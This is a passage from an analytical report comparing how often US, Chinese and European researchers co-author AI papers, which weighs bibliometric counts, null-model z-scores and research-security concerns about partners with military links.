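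The databases differ as well. Zhang and colleagues used Web of Science, which often omits conference proceedings. Hook used Dimensions with a narrow definition of AI and counted about 60,000 publications worldwide in 2024. For the same year, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 in OpenAlex.

Hook adds that China needs less reciprocal collaboration than its three partners do. This is partly arithmetic. By his count, China published as much in 2024 as the other three combined, so the same joint papers are a much smaller share of its total than of theirs.

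More recent data cover international papers in general. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on the *AI Frontier Index 2026Q1*, by the Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University. The index covers 118,000 papers from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. About 60% were collaborations between institutions, and the figure for international collaborations between institutions was 29.9%. That figure could be a share of all papers, which would make international work about as common as at the leading conferences in 2020–2024, or a share of the papers with several institutions, which would mean that only about 18% of all papers were international. The data do not show how much of this work involved the United States and China.

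### What each study counted

The studies differ in so many respects that few of their results contradict one another directly:

| Source | Papers covered | Period | Compared with | Result for US–China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI publications indexed by early 2022 | 2010–2021 | Earlier years | Slightly below the 2019 peak |
| ETO | AI articles in a merged collection | 2020–2021 | Previous year | Up about 3% |
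| Zhou and colleagues | 41 conferences and 139 journals in Microsoft Academic Graph | 1990–2021 | Each country's papers | Rising share of US papers, slightly falling share of Chinese papers |
| *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* | 13 leading conferences, with data from OpenAlex | 2020–2024 | All international collaboration | 12.4%, and about 8% in machine learning |
| Ellis | AI publications in Dimensions | 2000–2024 | Other partners | China ranks first |
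| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million papers in Web of Science | 2000–2025 | The whole network | Bifurcation from 2022 |
| WIRED | NeurIPS | 2024–2025 | All papers | 2.98%, then 2.67% |

Stanford HAI reported a dip, while ETO's data and the next AI Index show small increases. This is the clearest conflict between the sources, and late indexing can explain it.

The absolute numbers are even harder to reconcile. Stanford HAI's count for 2021 alone is about 70% of the National Science Board's total for twenty years, and five years at that rate would exceed the 46,000 papers that ETO found in a decade. A trend is therefore reliable only within a single series, and no public series of US–China papers uses one method from 2019 to 2025.

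### US–Europe papers after 2021

There is even less data on US–Europe papers. Gallo and colleagues' collaboration network ends in 2021, and the AI Index's count for that year covers the United Kingdom but not Europe as a whole. In that count, US–UK papers had almost tripled since 2010, while US–China papers had quintupled. The index also showed slight declines in collaboration between the United States and Europe, but these came from the same edition as the US–China dip and may have disappeared in the same way.

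The 2026 edition of the AI Index counts papers by country but has no series for joint papers. The underlying OpenAlex data would also currently be a poor basis for one. The share of AI publications without a known country rose to 39.3% in 2024, probably because OpenAlex's records changed. If those papers resemble the rest, a simple count would miss about two in five joint papers and show a steep fall for every pair of countries. OpenAlex also infers some affiliations from an author's most recent publications, which could place someone who has moved from Boston to Munich in the wrong country and create a false joint paper or hide a real one.

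ETO's tracker shows partners country by country, so adding up its figures for the European countries would count some papers more than once.

Hook's ranking treats the EU27 and the United Kingdom as separate partners of the United States, and China ranks above each of them. Together, the two must therefore have fewer than twice as many joint papers with the United States as China has. Europe could still be well ahead of China.

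In 2021, US–UK papers equalled about 37% of the number of US–China papers. Assuming that ratio still holds, US–Europe papers would outnumber US–China papers if US–EU27 papers exceeded about 63% of the US–China number, or somewhat more when papers with both British and EU27 authors are counted only once. In Mishra and Wang's data, US–Europe papers equalled about 61% of the US–China number in 2019. If that figure excludes the United Kingdom, a small change since then could have put either pairing ahead.

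In machine learning, the conference data show more US–Europe papers than US–China papers, because American papers with British authors and American papers with German authors each outnumber those with Chinese authors. In the other four groups, the US and China co-author more papers than any other two countries, but this does not settle whether the US co-authors more with China than with Europe as a whole.

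## Joint papers between China and Europe

China–Europe papers were the least common of the three pairings in the 2010s, but they kept increasing after growth in US–China papers stalled. By one count, they outnumbered US–China papers in 2022.

That count comes from *Report on the results of the research cluster on EU-China research cooperation*, which Brugner, Szüdi and colleagues published in September 2023 as part of ReConnect China, an EU-funded research project. They searched Web of Science for papers on AI, machine learning and big data from 2011 to 2022, and counted those with at least one address in China (including Hong Kong) and at least one in Europe (the EU27, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland).

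The search found about 57,000 papers. Brugner and colleagues give detailed results only for the 46,060 they could assign to a scientific field. The rest either appeared in publications outside the classification scheme or had a single author with posts in both China and Europe.

The yearly number of classified joint papers rose from 822 in 2011 to more than 9,500 in 2022, or by about 25% a year. It grew at least sevenfold for every European country. Some of the largest percentage increases mean little, because several small countries had only one or two papers in 2011. Poland's rise from 17 to 353 is more substantial.

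### China–Europe papers pass US–China papers

Brugner and colleagues also counted the other two pairings. The percentages below come from dividing the joint papers by each region's total output in the same data (592,000 papers for the United States, 736,000 for China and 793,000 for Europe):

| Pairing | Joint papers, 2011–2022 | Share of each region's output |
|---|---|---|
| US–Europe | 95,000 | 16.0% of US, 12.0% of European |
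| US–China | 75,000 | 12.7% of US, 10.2% of Chinese |
| China–Europe | 57,000 | 7.7% of Chinese, 7.2% of European |

Over the whole period, there were more US–China papers than China–Europe papers, but by 2022 the yearly number of US–China papers had stopped increasing and the number of China–Europe papers had passed it. US–Europe papers were still the largest group that year, at about 12,500, according to *EU27/AC-China* (Brugner and Szüdi, 2023), a policy brief based on the same data.

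This is nearly the reverse of Mishra and Wang's ranking for 2019. One possible reason is that Brugner and colleagues count the United Kingdom as part of Europe and Mishra and Wang may not. Adding an estimate of US–UK papers brings Mishra and Wang's US–Europe share to about 16% of American output, the same as in the table. This match makes it more likely that Mishra and Wang left the United Kingdom out, but it could be a coincidence, since the studies cover different years and define the field differently.

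The choice of papers probably matters too. Web of Science favours established Western journals, and the ReConnect search includes a lot of medicine, where US–Europe papers have long dominated.

### What remains without the United Kingdom

About 44% of the China–Europe papers have at least one author in the United Kingdom. Germany follows with 15%, France with 11%, Italy with 8%, the Netherlands with 7% and Spain with 6%. These shares overlap because full counting credits a paper to every country where it has an author. The United Kingdom's share is even higher among the European institutions with the most papers, accounting for nine of the top ten and 19 of the top 25. Brugner and Szüdi acknowledge that the volume would be "almost halved" without papers that include British authors.

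The United Kingdom's share hardly changed during the period, so the 44% can be applied to 2022 as well:

| China–Europe papers | Classified, 2011–2022 | Classified, 2022 | All, 2022 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 46,060 | 9,500 | 11,800 |
| With a UK author | 20,300 | 4,200 | 5,200 |
| Without a UK author | 25,800 | 5,300 | 6,600 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the proportion of unclassified papers was the same in 2022 as in the whole period. It is the right column to compare with the US–China total, which includes papers of every kind.

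The 75,000 US–China papers average 6,250 a year. The number in 2022 was almost certainly well above that average, because the field was much smaller at the start of the period. The 6,600 papers without a British author therefore probably did not outnumber US–China papers.

However, removing every paper with a British author is too strict a test for the EU27, because some of those papers also have an author in an EU country such as Germany. If there were 9,000 US–China papers in 2022, about 46% of the papers with British authors would also need an EU27 author for the EU27 to match that number. The actual share would have to be higher, because the 6,600 include papers whose only European authors are Swiss or Norwegian.

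The finding therefore holds for Europe as a continent but probably not for the European Union. Science|Business' *Europe overtakes US as biggest artificial intelligence research partner with China* (2023) reported the finding under a headline that is correct if "Europe" means the continent, and the article mentions the British share. Including the United Kingdom makes sense when describing where research happens. The distinction matters more for EU policy because, as Brugner and Szüdi point out, policymakers in Brussels can no longer draw on British universities' experience of working with China.

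### How far the search terms stretch the field

Brugner and colleagues used 210 search terms and included a paper if any of them appeared in its title, abstract or keywords. Some terms, such as "deep learning" and "computer vision", clearly refer to AI. Others, such as "cloud computing", "Internet of Things", "remote sensing" and "smart parking", refer to technologies that may or may not use it. "Principal component analysis" and "Markov chain" are general mathematical tools. "Clustering" is a machine learning method, but astronomers also use the word for the way galaxies group together. A few short terms probably matched unrelated papers, because "t5" and "albert" are names of language models but T5 is also a vertebra and Albert is also a first name.

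The team tried to limit this. For example, they excluded papers that matched only on "logistic regression" and reported p-values, to keep out ordinary statistical studies. The collection is still very large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 1.4 million AI papers in Web of Science for 2000–2025, while Brugner and colleagues found 2.6 million in the same database for a period less than half as long.

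The breakdown by field also shows how broad the collection is:

| Domain | Share of classified China–Europe papers |
|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 65% |
| Natural sciences | 18% |
| Health sciences | 12% |
| Economic and social sciences | 3% |
| Multidisciplinary journals | 2% |

Information and communication technologies account for 34% of the papers, and engineering for 20%. The subfield "AI & Image Processing" has only 17%, or about 7,800 papers. Networking and telecommunications has 12%, and geological and geomatics engineering, which includes much of the work on maps and satellite images, has 6%.

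The 17% understates the amount of AI, because the classification is based on the journal rather than the paper. A study that trains a neural network to find tumours would count as medicine if it appeared in a medical journal. But many of the other papers presumably apply a standard method to a problem from another field, and some may not involve AI.

Broad search terms inflate the counts for all three pairings, so they change the ranking only if one pairing has more of the borderline papers than the others. Telecommunications papers could change the ranking, since Europe and China have strong links in that industry through Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei. Brugner and colleagues break down only the China–Europe papers by field, so their results don't show whether the 2022 finding would hold with a narrower search.

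The search terms may also exaggerate the growth. Phrases such as "big data" and "Internet of Things" became much more common during the 2010s, so the search could miss a paper from 2011 but find one on the same kind of research from a few years later.

### A second count

MERICS's count of China–Europe papers in OpenAlex suggests that the growth is real. The annual number more than doubled between 2017 and 2021. From 2017 to 2022, MERICS found 36,951 AI papers in English with authors in China (including Hong Kong) and in the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway or Switzerland. This is fairly close to the ReConnect total for the same six years, which would be about 45,000 if the number of papers grew at a steady 25% a year. The United Kingdom's share in MERICS's data was 47%, close to the 44% in Web of Science, and Germany was again second, with 12%.

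China–Europe papers rose from around 5% of European AI output in 2017 to around 10% in 2021. Their share of China's English-language output rose more slowly, from 6% to 8%, because China's output was growing faster than Europe's. Roughly 80% of China's AI papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals. Counting those, China–Europe papers would make up less than 2% of China's AI output.

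The rise was much steeper in the United Kingdom, where papers with Chinese partners went from 11% of AI output in 2017 to 21% in 2021. For the rest of Europe, the 2021 share comes to between 6% and 8%, depending on which of MERICS's rounded figures are used. Papers with British authors made up only about 3% of China's English-language output. MERICS suggests that this imbalance may make Britain dependent on China, since losing Chinese partners and researchers would harm British research. But China's much larger output is enough to produce the difference between the two countries' shares.

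### Universities, companies and topics

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is by far the largest Chinese partner. Brugner and colleagues credit it with 4,632 of the classified papers, about 10%, against 1,936 for Tsinghua University in second place. The academy consists of more than 100 research institutes, so it isn't comparable to a university.

Outside the United Kingdom, Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands has the most papers in the ReConnect data, with 665. The other non-British institutions in the top 25 are the Technical University of Munich, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, Aalborg University in Denmark and the University of Oslo.

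Some pairs of universities work together much more than their overall positions would suggest:

| European university | Chinese university | Joint papers, 2011–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Mary University of London | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 102 |
| Aalborg University | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 78 |
| Technical University of Munich | Tongji University | 61 |
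| Aalto University (Finland) | Xidian University | 43 |

By contrast, Imperial College London and the University of Science and Technology of China, both much better known in AI, had only 15 joint papers.

MERICS also found that a few institutions have very strong ties and many have weak ones. Of the 527 German institutions with Chinese co-authors, 370 had fewer than ten joint papers. The Technical University of Munich had seven of the ten strongest links between German and Chinese institutions. MERICS gives it 1,348 papers, more than twice Delft's number in the ReConnect data, even though the MERICS data covers half as many years. MERICS also reports that 96 Chinese institutions each took part in more than 1,000 papers, which would require every paper in the collection to include at least 2.6 of them on average. MERICS may be counting links between institutions instead of papers, so its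 ranking is safer to use than its numbers.

Research groups and individuals started most of the papers in MERICS's data without a formal partnership. Many authors with European addresses were probably Chinese doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The British universities with the most joint papers had a campus in China or a cooperation agreement with a Chinese university.

Computer vision, data mining and computer networks were among the main topics of joint papers. Robotics, a European strength, was less common. Companies appeared on 8,457 papers, and Huawei wrote 534 with European partners. MERICS notes that Europe has no equivalent of Microsoft Research Asia, a large Western laboratory in Beijing, so such a laboratory is less likely to distort China–Europe counts than US–China ones.

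About half the papers disclosed their funding, and 80% of those had money from China, most of it from government programmes. At least 40% of all the papers therefore had some Chinese funding.

### Partners with military links

MERICS identified 16,386 papers, or 44% of its collection, with a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties to. These institutions include the National University of Defense Technology, which is the military's leading university, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", nominally civilian universities that supply much of the defence industry's research and staff.

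The 44% is the share of papers with such partners, not the share about military technology. The same universities wrote many papers with Europeans on medical and environmental uses of AI. On the other hand, MERICS left Tsinghua University out of its risk assessment, although Tsinghua does military AI research and trains students from the armed forces. Any such total depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to count.

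To find the more worrying cases, MERICS searched for papers on sensitive applications, such as surveillance and cybersecurity, written with partners that had a record in the same area. In a 2022 case, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, worked with the Chinese military's Information Engineering University on extracting data from satellite and aerial images. Automated targeting requires this ability. In a 2021 case, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield worked on a method for detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video with a Chinese university that runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security.

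### The view from a joint laboratory

Hardman's *Artificial Intelligence along the New Silk Road* gives an insider's account of research collaboration between China and Europe. She is a computer scientist at CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science, and in 2018 became European director of LIAMA, a joint Sino-European laboratory. LIAMA grew out of Songde Ma's personal connection to the French institute INRIA, where he took his doctorate in the 1980s. He returned to Beijing to lead the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and proposed the laboratory, which the two institutes founded in 1997.

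At first, the European partners mainly encouraged Chinese colleagues to publish internationally. Twenty years later, Hardman regarded the two sides as equals. But she thought many senior Europeans still judged Chinese research by what they had seen early in their careers, when it had a reputation for small improvements to known techniques.

Her other concern is how partners will use the results. A technique that helps radiologists recognise cancerous cells can also pick out facial features that distinguish ethnic groups. European researchers therefore avoid topics that could help the Chinese state control minorities. But refusing to collaborate offers limited protection, because European papers are freely available and anyone with the right training can adapt the code. MERICS accepts this argument only in part, since working together can also pass on knowledge that isn't in the published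 papers.

Money creates a similar dilemma. Public funding for AI research in Europe is scarce, so a Chinese company's offer can be very attractive to a researcher, but for the university the grant is a small part of the budget and could seriously damage its reputation. Amsterdam's two universities faced this dilemma when Huawei gave €3.5 million to their DREAMS lab, a project on multilingual search engines. Dutch media drew attention to Huawei's alleged role in the repression of the Uyghurs and to fears of espionage. The project, planned for 2021 to 2025, continued, but the controversy made research security a higher political priority, and Dutch universities adopted a national framework for it in 2021.

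Hardman still favours more collaboration and suggests health, energy and transport as areas where both sides would gain. MERICS gives similar examples, including faster drug discovery, earlier detection of cancer and lower energy use in 5G networks. It adds that China leads in computer vision, so Europeans could learn from it there. These benefits are plausible, but the examples show what researchers work on, not whether they needed to collaborate to achieve it.

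### After 2022

The most recent detailed figures cover all of science, not AI alone. Clarivate's *Global research collaboration is changing* shows that mainland China's joint papers with Western countries dipped between 2021 and 2022 and then recovered. Papers with Germany and especially the United Kingdom returned to their earlier level, but papers with the United States did not. The decline in US–China papers began in 2019.

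In a press release about the same research, Clarivate (2025) expected China's links with the EU27 to overtake its links with the United States soon. So the EU27 alone had not yet overtaken the United States as China's research partner in science as a whole, based on the latest data available in December 2025. This fits the estimate that it had probably not done so in AI in 2022, although the balance in AI could have changed since.

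Mainland China's share of British research collaboration across all fields also continued to grow, from 5.5% in 2015 to 14.4% in 2024, according to Clarivate's scorecard for the G20 countries (Clarivate, 2025). The United States remained the United Kingdom's largest partner.

In AI, by contrast, China had passed the United States as the largest partner of both the United Kingdom and the EU27 by 2024, according to Daniel Hook's findings, which Ellis summarises. Two years earlier, the United States was still ahead of China as Europe's partner, according to Brugner and Szüdi. The extra two years could explain the difference, but so could Hook's much narrower definition of AI. His ranking also doesn't show whether the EU27 or the United States is China's larger partner.

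Hung found that the EU27's share of the world's AI papers fell from 29.5% in 2000 to 12.4% in 2025.

Accounts of cooperation in 2026 describe projects and agreements, which do not reliably indicate the number of joint papers. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues map the EU's AI ties with twelve countries in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (2026). They identify China as the main partner in AI for cars, because some German manufacturers develop systems for their Chinese models in joint ventures there. They also warn that some European research programmes and suppliers contribute to systems in China and Israel that may have surveillance or military uses.

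Governments in China and Europe have continued official research cooperation, but mainly on subjects other than AI. *China, EU pushing ahead on joint research despite trade tensions* (Dang 2026) reports a joint research agreement for 2025–2027 that covers climate and agriculture. The agreement may produce some papers that use machine learning, but it is unlikely to have much effect on the total number of joint AI papers.

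## Joint papers compared with what size alone predicts

The United States and China publish so many AI papers that they would have many joint papers even if researchers picked foreign partners at random. The count of US–China papers therefore has to exceed the number that size alone would produce before it shows that researchers in the two countries seek each other out.

Imagine 28 countries with 1,000 links between them, where each link is a paper that two countries share. Every link counts towards two countries' totals, so the totals add up to 2,000. The largest country has 400, the second largest has 300, and the other 26 have 50 each. If researchers chose partners in proportion to these totals, the two largest countries would share

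400 × 300 ÷ 2,000 = 60 papers.

Suppose they share 45. The largest country's other 355 links come to about 14 per partner, so 45 is easily the highest number in the network, but it is 15 fewer than expected. If the number typically varies by 5 from one random network to the next (the standard deviation), the z-score is

z = (45 − 60) ÷ 5 = −3.

The two largest producers can therefore share the most papers and still collaborate less than expected. The ratio of observed to expected papers, here 0.75, measures how strong a tie is, while a z-score measures how unusual it is. *An empirical review of the different variants of the Probabilistic Affinity Index* (Chinchilla-Rodríguez, Bu and colleagues, 2020) traces this distinction through forty years of such measures. With a standard deviation of 15, the same shortfall would give a z-score of only −1.

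### A random network for comparison

Gallo and colleagues applied this idea to 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex. For each year they built a network of countries, with links weighted by the number of joint papers. They built a second network from citations between countries, using another 1.2 million papers that cite the AI papers.

In 2021, France shared more papers with Italy than with Tunisia, but its tie with Tunisia was about 2.7 times as strong relative to size. Italy had about ten times as many international collaborations as Tunisia (3,630 against 352), yet less than four times as many papers with France (198 against 52).

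The product formula in the toy example is only an approximation. In *Enhanced reconstruction of weighted networks from strengths and degrees*, Mastrandrea, Squartini and colleagues (2013) point out that it has no probability distribution, so it gives no standard deviation. Even a correct model that uses only the totals has a flaw, because it links almost every country to almost every other. Their solution, the enhanced configuration model, also preserves each country's number of partners. It is a maximum-entropy model, which means it spreads probability as evenly as possible across networks while keeping the average totals and partner numbers equal to the real ones.

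Gallo and colleagues drew 500 random networks from this model for each year. They averaged these networks to get the expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries, and used the spread to get the standard deviation. They did the same for citations, so each pair has two z-scores a year, which together trace a path from 2000 to 2021.

They then smoothed the paths over five-year windows, rescaled them to the same range and sorted them into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. In the first group, which they call scientific convergence, the z-scores for both joint papers and citations rise. In the second, scientific divergence, both fall. In the third, citation scores rise while collaboration scores fall, and in the fourth, citation scores fall while collaboration scores stay stable. Below, a country "moves towards" another if their path is in the convergence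 group and "away from" it if the path is in the divergence group.

### The United States and China

The number of joint US–China papers has grown since the 1990s, and since 2008 no other pair of countries has shared as many. But the number expected from size alone was higher and grew faster, so the z-score fell further below zero between 2000 and 2021. The same happened with citations.

The two countries also differ in their other partners. Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 over 2017–2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical connections to it, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar imbalance in Web of Science, where China leads in volume but the United States is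 still more influential in the network's structure.

The US–China tie was not significant, but this means less than it seems to. In the enhanced configuration model, the number of papers between two linked countries follows a geometric distribution, in which each additional paper is less likely than the last by a constant factor. When the expected number is large, the standard deviation of this distribution is almost equal to the mean. The z-score is then approximately

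z ≈ (observed ÷ expected) − 1.

A pair can't share fewer than zero papers, so a pair as large as the United States and China can't score much below −1. The toy pair, with 45 joint papers against an expected 60, would score about −0.25 instead of −3. To score above 2, a large pair needs about three times the expected number of joint papers. The missing US–China tie shows only that the two countries shared fewer than that. *Analytical maximum-likelihood method to detect patterns in real networks* (2011) cautions that z-scores are easy to interpret only for normally distributed quantities, and a geometric distribution is far from normal.

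This property protects the result from a common objection to z-scores. *Analysis of Triplet Motifs in Biological Signed Oriented Graphs* (2018), a comparison of biological networks, rescales its z-scores because they run higher in large networks. In many random models, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the count. If the toy network became ten times as large, the pair would share 450 papers instead of an expected 600, the standard deviation would rise from 5 to about 16, and z would drop from −3 to −9.5, although the ratio would still be 0.75. AI research has grown greatly since 2000, so this effect alone could have made the two countries appear to drift apart. In the main model used by Gallo and colleagues, the standard deviation grows in step with the mean, so the effect largely disappears.

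A more serious problem is how the model calculates the expected number. The simple formula allows a country to link to itself, which uses up 80 of the largest country's 400 links. Reassigning those links to other countries raises the expected number of links between the two largest countries from 60 to about 85. But if all 28 countries are linked to one another, solving the enhanced configuration model's equations for the toy network gives about 250.

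The model spreads each small country's 50 links fairly evenly over its 27 partners. A small country therefore shares about 6 papers with the largest country and 2 with each of the others, although the largest country is eight times its size. These papers are too few to reach the two largest countries' totals, so the model fills the gap with papers between those two.

This could make two countries appear to move apart only because one of them grew. Suppose the network initially has one country with 400 links and 32 countries with 50 each. If researchers have no preferences, the large country shares 12.5 papers with each partner, and the model gives the same number, so z is zero. One of the small countries then grows to 300 links while five others drop out, which produces the original toy network. If researchers still have no preferences, the two largest countries share about 85 papers, but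 the model gives 250, so z falls to about −0.7.

China grew in much the same way between 2000 and 2021. The toy network surely exaggerates the effect, because real AI research has many medium-sized producers that absorb some of the surplus. It is unknown how much of the measured divergence this effect explains, but rerunning the comparison with a null model in which researchers choose partners in proportion to size would show it.

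*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test, though it covers all of science rather than AI alone. It estimates how many papers pairs of cities would share given their output, their general tendency to collaborate and the distance between them, and treats the remaining difference as a preference between countries. Across 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022, the US–China preference was close to zero, often slightly negative, and fell further after 2015. This is evidence of a recent cooling, but not of a strong aversion or a steady decline since 2000.

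Okamura (2022), in *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'*, found a different trend using a third measure, affinity, which is the number of papers two countries share divided by the number that either or both published. US–China affinity rose strongly in AI and 14 other fields for about two decades, then began to fall in most of them around 2019. Okamura suggests that US efforts from around 2018 to stop technology flowing to China may have had a chilling effect.

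Two countries' affinity can rise even when they publish fewer joint papers than expected. If the totals in the toy example are all the papers each country publishes, the affinity is 2.9% when the smaller country has 50 papers and shares 12.5 with the larger one. When it has 300 and shares 45, the affinity is 6.9%, even though 45 is well below the expected number. Affinity more than doubles because the two countries have become more similar in size. Chinchilla-Rodríguez and colleagues report some consensus among specialists in favor of measures based on expected numbers over measures of overlap such as affinity.

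US–China collaboration most likely grew quickly in the 2000s and 2010s, but more slowly than the growth in China's AI research output alone would predict.

### Countries between the United States and China

Gallo and colleagues also tracked how close the 30 countries with the most AI papers were to the United States and China in co-authorship. The United Kingdom and Germany, the third- and fourth-largest producers, moved closer to the United States and further from China. The United Kingdom could move away from China even though British authors write many papers with Chinese colleagues, because the number of those joint papers can grow quickly but still more slowly than China's total output.

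France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the United States and China. Japan's ties with China strengthened faster than its ties with the United States, while France's did the opposite. Gallo and colleagues see the six countries as bridges that could keep knowledge flowing between the two, and argue that the European Union is well placed for this role because its members have followed different paths. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also want policymakers to support bridge nations.

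India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. India's tie with the United States weakened sharply but was still significant in 2017–2021. Spain, Australia, Brazil and Russia moved towards China but showed no clear trend in relation to the United States. The paper is inconsistent about Spain and Australia, because an earlier passage, based on the z-scores themselves, lists both among the countries that moved towards both the United States and China.

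Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other null models. The first uses the same kind of random network, the enhanced configuration model, which preserves a country's total only on average. The total therefore varies from one random network to the next, which widens the spread in the number of joint papers. To correct for this, they used a regression to remove the part of each link's variation that the two countries' totals explain.

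The second method, the local rewiring algorithm, shuffles the real network. It picks two links, say France–Italy and Japan–Canada, and swaps partners to make France–Japan and Italy–Canada. Each country keeps exactly the same total, but its number of partners can change. Gallo and colleagues produced 1,000 shuffled networks for each year.

All three models show the United States and China moving apart, and the United Kingdom and Germany moving towards the United States and away from China. The results for the bridge countries are much less stable:

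| Country | Main model | Corrected for variation in totals | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Germany | Towards the US, away from China | Towards the US, away from China | Towards the US, away from China |
| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Towards China, away from the US | Towards China, away from the US | Towards China, away from the US |
| France, Netherlands, Israel | Towards both | Towards both | Towards only one |
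| Italy, Canada, Japan | Towards both | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Australia | Towards China | Towards both | Towards neither |
| Spain | Towards China | Towards China | Towards neither |

With rewiring, no country moves towards both the United States and China. This result appears only in the supplement, while the main text says that both alternatives corroborated the findings. The supplement's caption to the rewiring results names Canada, France, Italy and Japan as moving towards both, which contradicts the accompanying text and looks like a leftover from the main analysis.

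Gallo and colleagues have a good reason to trust rewiring less. To avoid bias, the algorithm accepts a swap with a probability of one divided by the product of the two links' weights. If two pairs of countries share 1,000 papers each, it accepts only one in a million attempted swaps between them. The heaviest links may therefore hardly be shuffled, which would leave the "random" network too close to the real one. This makes the rewiring results weak evidence against the bridge countries. The corrected model is also weak evidence for them, because it relies on the same kind of random network as the main model. The bridge finding is plausible, but it depends on the choice of null model.

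Sorting the paths into four groups adds to the uncertainty. The k-means algorithm returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, whether or not the paths fall naturally into that number. With rewiring, the fourth group instead contained pairs whose collaboration had strengthened more than their citations, so Gallo and colleagues renamed it and counted its members as converging. The rescaling also removes the size of each change before the sorting, so a small change can end up in the same group as a large one. Gallo and colleagues measured size separately by comparing the z-scores for 2000 and 2021, so anything unusual in those two years can affect the result. The United Kingdom and Germany moved towards the United States slowly according to the main model but quickly according to the corrected one.

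### Distance and language

None of these null models accounts for the distance between two countries or whether they share a language. Tang and colleagues compared pairs of countries using AI papers up to 2019 and found that countries collaborated less when they were far apart or had different income levels, and more when both used English. The income gap had the largest coefficient, and the effect of English was small. Their statistical model explained only a modest part of the differences between pairs.

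Some of the US–China shortfall is therefore expected, because the two countries are far apart and have different languages. But distance and official languages don't change, so they can explain a trend only if their influence changes.

In the model of Wu and colleagues, distance reduced co-authorship more in 2022 than in 2000. The expected number of joint papers falls with distance raised to a power, and the average power rose from 0.37 to 0.48. Doubling the distance reduced the expected number by about 23% in 2000 and 28% in 2022. Between those years, the expected number for two countries 10,000 km apart therefore fell by about 22% relative to that for a similar pair 1,000 km apart. A null model without distance would make ties between the United States and China appear to weaken, and China's ties with nearby countries such as South Korea and Singapore appear to strengthen.

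Wu and colleagues found that the preference for US–China collaboration fell after 2015, even after allowing for distance. Their results also support the idea that China has become more attractive to other countries. Before 2010, countries on average preferred to collaborate with the United States over China, but this preference gradually reversed afterwards.

### Collaboration within Europe

Gallo and colleagues found that Europe's largest AI producers, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy, each had significant ties with smaller neighbours but, surprisingly, not with one another. Between 2000 and 2021, ties among the large producers weakened, while their ties with smaller countries tended to strengthen. The researchers compare the result to a wheel with several hubs, each connected to its own spokes, and conclude that European AI research lacks internal integration.

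The model could produce this pattern by itself, because it overestimates the expected number of papers between large countries and underestimates the number between large and small ones. In the toy network without preferences, the second-largest country would have a z-score above 4 with each of the 26 small countries and a negative score with the largest. The same effect may have added to the United States' 46 significant ties. It does not explain why China, with a similar number of international collaborations, has only 17.

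Studies of science as a whole describe a more cohesive Europe. Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners*, used Scopus to calculate how much more often a country's papers have a co-author in a partner country than other papers do. A ratio of 1 means that collaboration is as frequent as the two countries' output would predict. These are the averages for the EU-14, the western and southern European countries that joined before 2004 (without the United Kingdom):

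| Partner of the EU-14 | Ratio in 2024, all fields |
|---|---|
| EU-13 (members that joined from 2004) | 1.11 |
| Other EU-14 countries | 0.92 |
| United Kingdom | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.53 |
| China | 0.29 |

By this measure, the older members form a stable core that still includes the United Kingdom after Brexit. Their ties with the United States are weaker than those within Europe, and their ties with China are weaker still. The ratios cannot be compared with the z-scores, partly because Hladchenko divides by all of a country's papers, while Gallo and colleagues count only international ones. A country that publishes mostly domestic papers, as China does, will have a low ratio with nearly every partner.

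EU-funded projects also show little sign that large countries avoid each other. *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (2026) predicted the number of joint projects between each pair of countries from their populations, income per person and distance. From the fifth programme onwards, the prediction accounted for 80–90% of the variation between pairs, and distance had almost no effect in the later programmes. A model based mainly on size would probably not fit so well if the largest countries systematically avoided one another. But these projects cover all fields, and the EU requires many of them to include several countries, so researchers may behave differently when they are free to choose their co-authors.

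It is therefore safer to say that Europe's large AI producers have strengthened their ties with smaller neighbours than that they have weakened their ties with each other.

### The years after 2021

Gallo and colleagues' citation data run to 2023, but their collaboration data end in 2021, before the period of "strategic bifurcation" that Zhang, Wang and colleagues date from 2022. A country that Gallo and colleagues classify as a bridge may have stopped being one since 2021. The final years of the collaboration data also include the pandemic, and smoothing over five-year windows makes any sudden break around 2020 harder to see.

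Adding later years from the same source would be complicated because OpenAlex's recent records are missing more affiliations. Hladchenko (2026), in *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states*, dealt with this by keeping only articles with at least one citation, and got results broadly similar to those from Scopus. Very recent papers have had little time to be cited, so this filter would remove many of them.

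With this filter, her figures for all fields run to 2024. They show China as the weakest of the partners she compared, including the United States, for both the older and the newer EU members. The figures measure the level of collaboration across all of science, so they don't show whether France, Italy and the Netherlands have kept moving towards China in AI.

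## How much citation impact each pairing accounts for

Measures of citation impact distinguish highly cited papers from uncited ones, which count equally in a tally of papers. Different measures can rank the pairings differently. In Mishra and Wang's data, US–China papers had more total impact than US–Europe papers, but less impact per paper.

### Raw citations

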